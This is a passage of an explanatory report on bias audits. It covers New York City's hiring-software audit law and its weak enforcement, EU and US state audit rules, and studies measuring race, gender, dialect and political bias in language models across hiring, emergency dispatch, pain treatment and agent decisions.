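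If there is not enough historical data, auditors can use "test data", which the rule barely defines. About 16% of the reports did so. Some audits used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, which would make almost any tool look fair. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the auditor had to leave them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a people in a group are known to have applied, s of them were selected, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

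s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x).

Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants who said they were women, an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30% and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected all 50 instead, the rate for women would be 95 ÷ 150 = 63%, higher than the rate for men.

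By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%, which still leaves many audits whose main result depends on people the auditor knew nothing about.

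### Looking for the audits

To find out how many employers were complying, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audit reports and notices as a job seeker would. The students searched in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

| | Employers checked | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to applicants |
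|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study cannot show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgment. Two employers could buy the same software, and only one would need an audit because it gave the score more weight than any other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

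Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, because it may have no duty to publish one. The researchers list seven possible explanations. The employer may use no such tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have had an audit and kept it secret, or posted it somewhere the students didn't find. It may also send its notices to applicants by email or post. Only some of these would be violations.

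The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply. Stopping would also produce no audit report, and whether it helped applicants depends on how fairly people made the decisions instead.

The audits that employers did publish had mostly favorable results. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. The researchers thought it unlikely that almost no employer in the sample used a tool with a ratio below 0.8. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

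Gerchick and colleagues studied a larger, later collection of audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are closer than they look, because a full audit has 23 ratios, many for small groups, so a low one will often turn up even if nearly all the others are high. All the low ratios in the later study came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

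Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the reports because the city keeps no central list. Some employers replaced last year's report with a new one at the same web address, so the old results disappeared. Only 13 of the 25 reports they found from 2023 had a successor from 2024, although the law requires a yearly audit for as long as the employer uses the tool.

### What the auditors said

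Auditors' accounts gave reason to suspect that bad results were going unpublished. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Several firms had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. In the auditors' experience, many tools on the market, and possibly most, failed the four-fifths rule. The sample was small, but the auditors had seen results that were unavailable to outside researchers.

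Most of them liked the idea of the law but thought it worked badly. They put much of the blame on the definition of a covered tool, and those who knew how the law had been drafted said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it. In public comments on the draft rules, civil society groups warned that employers would use the "substantially assist" wording to declare themselves exempt, while industry groups wanted to keep it. The wording stayed in the rules.

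Auditors also had trouble getting data. The law puts its duties on employers, because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere, but the vendor often holds the data. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get it. Others faced non-disclosure agreements between the vendor and the client. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules do not allow. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, as in the general population.

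An auditor could also choose the data to suit the client. One told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though this auditor would not do so. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law even lets an auditor leave out whole periods of historical data if the report discloses the omission. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe related problems that their firm, Eticas, met when it built software to carry out these audits. They list data reliability and the choice of metrics among the issues other cities should address before copying the law.

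The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor was. Some only calculated the ratios, while others also helped clients prepare or advised them on how to improve the results. Two would not call themselves auditors because they gave advice, which they thought an independent auditor should never do. Some employers had used another department of their own company, which they considered independent enough. The city's rule clearly excludes this, since such auditors work for the employer.

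### The city's enforcement

DCWP depended on complaints to find violations, but a rejected applicant rarely has enough information to complain. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote their paper.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's first two years of enforcement and called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. The staff also found at least 17 possible problems in 32 companies' published audits, where DCWP had found one. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

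The companies in the 17 cases had posted their audits, so DCWP only had to read them carefully. Null compliance explains why the department might struggle to act against an employer that posts nothing, but it doesn't explain these cases.

DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning sent to clients in November, the law firm WilmerHale says it expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Most of the department initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, though, so other work may draw the department's attention away from hiring audits.

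### Audits and data access in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires these companies to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company is meeting its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content, damage to elections and harm to fundamental rights.

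Fundamental rights include protection from discrimination, so an auditor might ask whether a platform has looked for bias in how it delivers job adverts. Ali and colleagues measured such bias by buying adverts on Facebook, but Article 37 does not require auditors to measure it. A platform with a reasonable process for assessing the risk could pass even if its job adverts still reached mostly men.

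The rules on independence are stricter than New York's. In the 12 months before an audit, the audit firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters audited. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. These conditions address the mixing of advice and auditing that Groves and colleagues found in New York, although the platform still chooses the firm.

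The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the platform has a month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not doing so. It must later publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential material. The first reports under the Act came out in late 2024, and auditors found several platforms in breach of at least some of their duties. Not all laws require publication. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) points out that many audit reports can stay secret, which makes it harder to learn what a good audit looks like.

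Article 40 helps independent auditors more directly by letting researchers apply to a national regulator for access to a large platform's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk, but must suggest another way to provide the data. This route opened in October 2025. A separate provision covers data that is already public on the platform, without requiring the same approval.

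The Digital Services Act's rules on access to public data are a big change for researchers who once risked prosecution for scraping. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to this data.

### Laws that let companies check themselves

The EU's AI Act classes software used in hiring, lending and education as "high-risk". Makers of such software must manage the risks, check their training data for possible bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. This covers more than Local Law 144 does, but makers of hiring software assess it themselves, with no outside auditor. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

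Colorado passed a similar law in 2024, which requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Companies that use these systems would have to assess their impact every year, but again would not need an outside auditor. Lawmakers later delayed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, amid pressure to rewrite it. A separate Colorado law on bias in insurance took effect in November 2023, and Groves and colleagues note that it does not require independent audits either.

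Self-assessment costs less than an outside audit, but these laws don't require companies to publish their assessments in full. Outside researchers therefore couldn't study Colorado's assessments the way Gerchick and colleagues studied New York's audits. Regulators can ask for the documents, but that helps only if they have the staff to read them.

### Illinois and California in 2026

The newest American laws mostly address a different kind of harm, the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. In July 2026 Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which requires the largest developers of advanced AI models to have an independent audit every year. Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for such laws, describes the developers' other duties in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing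 catastrophic risks, which covers their cybersecurity and internal governance, and must report on new models before releasing them. The law also sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results.

The developer has to arrange the audit, so presumably it will also pay for it. The subjects the Transparency Coalition lists do not include bias. Unless a developer chose to include discrimination in its plan, it could meet all of those duties even if its model ranked Black applicants below equally qualified white ones.

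California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for "independent verification organizations", which would assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. As the Transparency Coalition describes them, neither law requires developers to have an audit. Whether these auditors look at bias will depend on the standards and on which state laws they check systems against. Virginia has so far asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

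According to the Transparency Coalition, AB 1405 also forbids anyone who is not registered from offering or conducting an AI audit. Taken literally, the ban would cover a newspaper that tests a chatbot for bias, or a professor who sends made-up CVs to a hiring tool. The law's definition of an audit is therefore important, because most of the audits that exposed serious problems before 2020 were done by people who would have had no reason to register.

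### Whether standards should come first

Illinois has required audits of AI developers before anyone has agreed how to do them. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) presents the objection that the law calls for an audit by a profession that does not exist. Without the standards and liability that restrain financial auditors, an AI auditor can approve almost anything, and the company gets a certificate that impresses customers but means little.

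The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment because it reduces conflicts of interest and brings in other kinds of expertise. But it warns that tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know are still very hard to build, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most.

Supporters of mandates can argue that the profession will not develop until companies are required to hire auditors, since auditors have struggled to persuade them to volunteer. New York's law created a market for audits and led to 116 being made public, where very few had been before. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had also pushed clients to think more broadly about their use of AI. One described it as a bad but necessary first attempt, like the first pancake of a batch.

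New York's experience only weakly supports the view that standards must come first. Auditors there already had a standard, fairly simple calculation. The law failed mainly because employers could decide that it did not apply to them, vendors could withhold data, and DCWP did not check. A city council can fix those problems without waiting for an auditing profession to develop. It could require every employer that uses hiring software to register that use, which would largely end null compliance, and it could put duties on vendors as well as employers where it has the power. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public archive of audits, a standard format, and a rule against deleting old reports.

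The case for waiting is stronger for the audits that Illinois wants. Catastrophic risk has no equivalent of the impact ratio, so two competent auditors could examine the same developer and disagree completely about whether its safeguards are adequate. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) applies one proposed set of common criteria to Local Law 144, but criteria for measuring hiring gaps won't transfer easily to an AI developer's plan for preventing a disaster.

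An auditor can check some things in Illinois now, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported the results accurately. Starting with these checks would give auditors experience and produce reports that others could compare, while California's working groups write their standards. However, a developer could advertise a successful check of its paperwork as proof that its model is safe. Something similar has already happened in New York, where one vendor announced that its audit had made sure its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not report how many applicants were in each group.

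## Audits of language models for bias, from 2020

New York's law was written for tools that score applicants or sort them into yes and no. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can also write a reference, suggest a salary or rank an emergency call, so an auditor first has to decide which output to test. Researchers have changed their minds about this several times since 2020. The models have changed even faster, so findings about GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, leading models of 2023, are now out of date.

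### From word lists to decisions

The earliest tests measured associations between words. Language software represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The Word Embedding Association Test, which *Bias in AI systems* describes, checks whether men's names are closer than women's names to words about careers, and women's names closer to words about family. Each name gets a score:

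average similarity to the career words − average similarity to the family words.

Suppose "John" has similarities of 0.30 and 0.20, and "Amy" has 0.18 and 0.32. Subtracting the second similarity from the first gives scores of 0.10 for "John" and −0.14 for "Amy". The test compares the average score of a list of men's names with that of a list of women's names. A gap means the software has absorbed a stereotype from its training text, but it doesn't mean the software would treat John and Amy differently.

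Sentence templates came closer to what a language model does. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions one study that put different groups in the blank in sentences such as "The ___ should work as a", had models complete them, and compared the professions they added. Other tests used pairs of sentences. For the 2020 dataset CrowS-Pairs, crowd workers wrote one sentence that expressed a stereotype and a near-copy about another group, and researchers checked which sentence a model gave a higher probability. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, repeat the common criticism that such rigid sentences may not predict how a model behaves in real use.

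Researchers then let models write freely. *Exploring the occupational biases and stereotypes of Chinese large language models* cites a study in which GPT-2 wrote stories about people of different nationalities, and the stories' emotional tone revealed a bias against countries with fewer internet users. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT write letters for 30 pairs of imaginary surgeons who differed only in name and pronouns, and compared the letters on 32 measures of language. Free text is realistic but hard to score. With 32 measures and a 5% significance level, one or two will usually differ by chance unless researchers correct for the number of comparisons.

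Since about 2023, most audits have used simulated decisions. The auditor gives the model a case to decide and changes only a name or a description between versions, as in a correspondence test.

### One prompt pair and its score

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, wrote 70 such cases with a language model's help, covering decisions from mortgages to parole. The researchers worked at Anthropic and tested its own Claude 2.0, so this was in-house work. One case asks whether a firm should offer someone a job:

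- Version A: "The applicant is a 30-year-old white female accountant…"
- Version B: "The applicant is a 30-year-old Black male accountant…"

The rest is identical apart from pronouns. The applicant has an excellent degree and glowing references but little experience with the firm's financial systems, and would need a lot of training.

The researchers took the probability that the model gave to "yes" as its next word, divided it by the total for "yes" and "no" to get a share p, and converted p to log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). If p is 60% for version A and 65% for version B, the log odds are 0.41 and 0.62, a difference of 0.21 in favour of the applicant in version B. The researchers averaged such differences over all 70 cases to give each group a discrimination score relative to a 60-year-old white man.

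Log odds can show small leanings that are not visible in yes-or-no answers, but the same score can correspond to different changes in probability. A score of 0.5 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 62%, but a 95% chance only to 97%. An employer who saw only the answers would probably not notice the second change.

Combining the 70 cases with nine ages, three genders and five racial groups produced 9,450 questions. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and penalised people over 60. The racial effects were much smaller when the prompt gave a name instead of stating the person's race, and for Black names the effect was not statistically significant. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal removed most of the differences, but this remedy may be unreliable. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by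 Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions of this kind stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

### The hiring audits

Two audits from 2024 found penalties for minority applicants. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, had five models write more than two million emails telling applicants the result of a job application. The prompt supplied a first name and sometimes the job and the applicant's qualifications, but not the result, so the model had to make one up. Acceptance rates for the best-treated and worst-treated groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Hispanic men had the lowest acceptance rate in three of the five models. In the other two, white women and Hispanic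 women did.

In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to score ten CVs under 32 different names, running each version 50 times. The differences were modest and reflected the make-up of the existing workforce. Women's names scored lower for jobs done mostly by men, and the names of people of colour scored lower than white people's names in fields with more white workers. The researchers also had the model write CVs from only a name. It gave women's CVs less experience, and it gave many CVs with Asian and Hispanic names foreign degrees or imperfect English.

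In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, which they obtained through a public records request. For each of 801 applicants, they made eight versions of the application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and had the models rate them from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above white ones. The results changed little when the researchers reworded the prompt or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

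They also calculated impact ratios for the original applications, as New York's law requires. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white ones if only a top rating of 5 counted as selection, but worse if a 4 was enough. The ratios were imprecise and, unlike comparisons between the matched versions, reflected real differences between applicants as well as the model's bias.

Combinations of race and sex, which the Pymetrics audit left out, also affect how language models rate job applicants. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which five models scored about 361,000 invented CVs out of 100. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. Averaged over both sexes, Black applicants scored only 0.07 points lower than white applicants,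 which nearly hides the penalty for Black men. If employers advanced everyone with at least 80 points, this penalty would cut Black men's chances of advancing by 1.4 percentage points. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, also found that Black men fared especially badly in a simulation of software that ranks CVs.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) made the broadest comparison of models so far in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They built 24,024 pairs of applications for about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies and asked 14 models whether to call each applicant. GPT-3.5 recommended calling only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points across all pairs. Every model released since 2024 either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by at most 3.0 points. Most of the newer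 models also favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

These gaps are not trivial compared with those among human employers. Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names made employers 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact an applicant.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias has reversed between generations of models, but their panel contains only one model from 2023, and other tests of newer models still show an advantage for men. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 real job adverts and asked mid-sized open-source models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview. Most models tended to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs.

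Keita and colleagues found that language models estimated higher salaries for men than for women. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and had five models estimate a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior one. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men's versions in all ten combinations of model and role. The versions also differed in their adjectives, with words like "decisive" in men's CVs and "empathetic" in women's. When the researchers gave both the same adjectives, the name, title and pronouns still raised men's estimates in four of eight cases, and accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap in those cases.

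GPT-3.5 shows how much the task matters, because all these researchers except Wilson and Caliskan and the Chaturvedis are known to have tested it.

| Audit | Task for GPT-3.5 | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Score a CV | Whoever fitted the job's existing workforce |
| An and colleagues | Write an acceptance or rejection | Hispanic women most often accepted (28.2%), Hispanic men least (24.5%) |
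| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate a teaching applicant | Women and minorities |
| VoxDev | Score a CV | Women; Black men did worst |
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to a callback | White applicants and men |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Men |

Differences between versions of GPT-3.5 may explain some of the conflicting findings, but not all of them. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two CV-screening studies of the same version. One found extensive racial and gender bias. The other found neither, but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

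It is also unclear why newer models so often favour women and minorities. In the published version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers may have overcorrected when they tried to remove bias after the main training. This is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing the same model before and after those efforts. All of these audits tested models rather than the products that employers use. Court cases may come closer to examining a real product. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

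### Speaking well of a group and penalising its speech

An applicant's writing can signal race even when the name does not. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models short texts in African American English and standard American English, then asked about each writer without mentioning race. They adapted the method from linguistics experiments in which listeners hear the same speaker in two dialects. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English than for speakers of standard American English, and in hypothetical trials convicted them and sentenced them to death more often.

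Yet when the researchers asked directly about Black people, the newer models mostly gave favourable descriptions. This is probably because developers train models using people's ratings of their answers. Hostile remarks about a racial group get bad ratings, so a model learns to avoid them when a question is visibly about race. A question about someone who writes "he be working" is not visibly about race, so this training has little effect on the answer, and associations from the original training text can still affect it. Hofmann and colleagues found that this kind of training widened the difference between how models describe Black people and how they judge the group's speech.

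The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the results may not hold for current models. The method remains important because a model could pass every name-based hiring audit above and still rate a cover letter lower because of its dialect.

### Emergency calls in two languages

Police dispatchers in the United States grade calls by urgency, and some call centres already use AI to sort non-emergency ones. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 11 models graded 15 invented calls, each in two versions, on a scale from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (immediate specialised response). In calls testing for religious or racial bias, one version described someone as wearing Islamic dress, having a Muslim name or being a Black man, and the other left that detail out. In calls testing for gender bias, one version had a woman where the other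 had a man. Each model graded every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 answers.

The score is the average grade for the first version minus the average for the second. These are some of the larger differences, averaged over all the models:

| Call | Detail that differed | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man leaves a bag at a subway station | He appears to be Muslim | +0.39 | +0.23 |
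| Man with a backpack waits near a monument | He appears to be Muslim | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Stranger follows the caller home | The stranger is a Black man | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Stranger follows the caller home | The caller is a woman, not a man | +0.27 | +0.37 |

The Mandarin figure for the Black stranger could be due to chance. If models simply repeated stereotypes, they would treat calls about Muslim and Black suspects as more urgent everywhere, but two of these rows show the opposite. A few models produced most of the drop in the monument call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its grade by 1.7 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin. A lower grade isn't necessarily kinder, because the frightened caller waits longer for the police.

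The clearest pattern was that the effect of the details depended on the type of call. Six of the 15 calls described violence in progress, such as a stabbing, and the details made little difference to them, an average of 0.015 in either direction. The average was 0.207 for the other nine, which described situations such as loitering or an abandoned bag. Part of the reason is that the instructions required level 4 for violence in progress, which left the models little to decide. But real dispatchers also have rules for obvious emergencies and have to use judgment for the rest.

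The average gender difference was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English (0.154 against 0.079), while the race difference was about twice as large in English (0.109 against 0.055). An audit in only one of these languages would have understated either the gender or the race difference. The study's significance tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence, because the models ran on settings that make answers nearly repeatable and the 30 runs used only ten different wordings of each call.

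### Pain treatment

Doctors in the United States give minority patients less pain relief than white patients, and in 2021 researchers found treatment differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, repeated the test on newer systems. The larger of their two studies covered 17 models in 24 configurations, since some models ran with different settings. Most configurations judged 50 cases written by clinicians, and all judged six shorter cases. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and either stated the patient's identity or implied it with a name. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid.

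In an early trial, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. The researchers removed the ratings because a copied number can't reveal bias.

They then made 1,386 comparisons with a white man in the same case. That many tests at the 5% level could produce up to about 69 false positives on average if there were no differences. Only 25 comparisons had p-values below 5%, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

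A result like this might only mean that the study was too small, so the researchers also calculated how large a difference the data could rule out. In 237 of 238 comparisons of pain ratings on the clinicians' cases, they could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point. Opioid decisions were less certain, and a margin wide enough to cover every comparison would have to allow for differences of up to 16 percentage points in how often patients were offered one. The audit is therefore good evidence that these models rate pain equally, but weaker evidence of equal treatment.

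It did find six statistically significant differences under a milder correction, which counted only the comparisons within each model and outcome. All six favoured Black patients. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, offered Black men an opioid about 10 percentage points more often than white men when it reasoned before answering.

Like the auditors of online prices, the researchers measured the noise, in this case how often a model changed its answer when asked the same question again. Changing the patient's identity changed the answer only slightly more often, typically by half a percentage point. The choice of model mattered far more. The share of answers that recommended the higher opioid dose for the white male patient ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

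### Politicians, countries and companies

Elbouanani and colleagues swapped the names of public figures, countries and companies rather than those of private people. They asked models to label sentences, such as one reporting that X kept business ties secret. The correct label depends only on the rest of the sentence, so changing the name should not change the answer. They used 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries, with four tasks for each kind of name and about 1,000 sentences per task. They tested 16 models in three languages with four prompt styles, for a total of about 1.9 billion data points.

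For each sentence, they calculated

(score with this name − average score over all names) ÷ standard deviation over all names,

where a higher score means a more favourable label, and then averaged over sentences. Sweden came out at +0.62 and North Korea at −1.26, Jacinda Ardern at +0.55 and Donald Trump at −0.87. Politicians of the left and centre averaged +0.04, and those of the right and far right −0.05. Western countries and companies did better than those of poorer regions.

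Dividing by the standard deviation makes different sentences comparable, but it also removes the size of the effect. A name that moved a model's probability of a favourable label from 90.0% to 90.1% could get a score of the same size as one that moved it from 90% to 80%, depending on how much the other names varied. The audit therefore shows reliably which names the models favour, but not how often a name would change a decision. It covers only classification by models whose parameters anyone can download. GPT and Gemini were too expensive to include.

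Unexpectedly, models gave China and Russia less favourable scores in Chinese and Russian than in English. Overall, effects were more than twice as large in English. Training models to follow instructions made the differences smaller but did not reverse them. This is some evidence against the theory that later training reversed the bias in hiring, though the results for politicians may not apply to job applicants.

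Earlier audits of political slant mostly gave models questionnaires, such as the Political Compass, which places people on a scale from left to right. Critics object that hardly anyone uses a chatbot this way. A forced choice between "agree" and "disagree" may be a poor guide to how the model would summarise the news. The entity audit avoids this objection by giving models practical tasks, but a low score for a politician does not prove that the model is partisan. Politicians who have been in more scandals may score worse whatever their party, because the model associates their names with misconduct.

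Developers have measured political slant themselves. In late 2025 OpenAI tested its models with questions worded from different political positions and looked for signs of bias, such as one-sided coverage or the model giving its own opinion. Anthropic gave models pairs of requests from opposite sides, for example to defend each party's policy on the same issue, and checked whether the answers were equally helpful. Both companies reported that their recent models did well.

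These tests resemble real use more than a questionnaire does, but each company chose the topics, the definition of bias and the grader, which was also a language model. A grader may not detect a slant that it shares with the model it is grading. Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy, since two equally persuasive essays are a poor result if one side has its facts wrong. Anthropic published its test, so outsiders can at least repeat it with a different grader.

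### An atlas of bias in agents

Audits of hiring and medicine examine decisions that are widely recognized as important. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for bias in the many small decisions, not covered by any law, that AI agents make while carrying out tasks for users. GPT-5.4 wrote the scenarios, based on a US government survey of how people spend their time, and crowd workers judged which results deserved attention. For CrowS-Pairs, crowd workers had written the test itself.

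For each scenario, the model generated 20 characters per group, with groups differing in race, gender or politics, and chose between two reasonable actions as each character. The score is the highest share of any group choosing a given action minus the lowest. In one scenario, 25% of very conservative characters filled in the census online and all the characters in the other groups did, which gives a score of 0.75. In another, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one.

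The researchers kept 506 cases with significant differences. This count is a poor measure of how common such bias is, because they were searching for it. If a scenario showed no difference, the model could rewrite it up to three times. Four attempts at the 5% level give up to a 19% chance of a false alarm. Over the 804 combinations of activity and trait they tested, that could produce about 150 cases, so chance doesn't explain most of the 506. Two other models, from Google and Alibaba, also ranked the groups in much the same order in over 90% of the 306 cases the researchers retested.

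Those 306 cases went to 500 US adults, who saw two at a time and chose the one that more urgently needed review. The researchers turned 8,010 choices into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every case a strength so that

chance of choosing case 1 over case 2 = e^(strength 1) ÷ (e^(strength 1) + e^(strength 2)).

When different people judged the same pair of cases, they made the same choice only 53% of the time. Even so, 36 cases ranked clearly above average and 34 clearly below. People gave priority to cases with higher stakes and to cases where everyone in a group acted alike. The size of the gap mattered only for political groups.

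Cases about gender ranked lowest. The written comments suggest this was because participants often accepted a difference that matched what they already believed, which makes crowds poor judges of stereotypes they share. When male characters called a child's carer more often than female characters did, one participant thought the numbers must be wrong because women are more attentive to children.

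### Where the audits agree and differ

Ambiguity mattered in hiring as well as in dispatch. When An and colleagues described applicants as highly qualified, Mistral 7B accepted 98% to 99% of every group. When the description was "somewhat qualified", it accepted 53% of white men but 43% of white women. An auditor who tests only very strong or very weak candidates could miss this ten-point gap. The pain audit's results also call for caution, because about half the configurations that judged the clinicians' cases offered nearly every patient an opioid, which left little room for discrimination.

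The way a prompt reveals identity also seems to affect the results. Claude 2.0 favoured non-white people more when the prompt stated their race than when it implied it with a name, and all six surviving differences in the pain audit came from prompts that stated the patient's race. Dialect, the least explicit signal, produced a penalty. This evidence is only suggestive because the studies used different models and tasks, but an auditor who states everyone's race may be testing the situation in which models are least likely to disadvantage non-white people.

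Some developers' models showed large differences in more than one audit. DeepSeek's models had the largest average differences in the dispatch audit, the second-largest preference for women in Gao and colleagues' callback audit, and three or more of the six surviving differences in the pain treatment audit. However, each audit tested a different DeepSeek version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second-largest average differences in dispatch, almost entirely because of religion. Model size did not consistently predict bias. The largest Llama 2 model treated names most evenly in the hiring emails, but larger models showed stronger preferences in the entity audit.

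The effect of language also varied. Mandarin roughly doubled the gender differences in dispatch and halved the racial ones, while Chinese and Russian reduced most of the differences between politicians, countries and companies. A call centre that serves Mandarin speakers would have to test its own model on Mandarin calls, including the ambiguous ones.

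## When the design of a language model audit produces its result

In 2024 Nghiem and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 to choose from a set of job candidates and to set a salary for one candidate at a time. The models preferred candidates with women's names when choosing, but set lower salaries for women than for equally qualified men. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compares eight earlier audits, including this one. Two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results.

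Gao and colleagues found that racial bias changed direction between older and newer models, which may account for some of the disagreement. But a difference between models can't explain why one model would favour women in one task and men in another. Lukk suspected that the question format was responsible, and varied it while keeping everything else the same.

### Rating, ranking and dividing money

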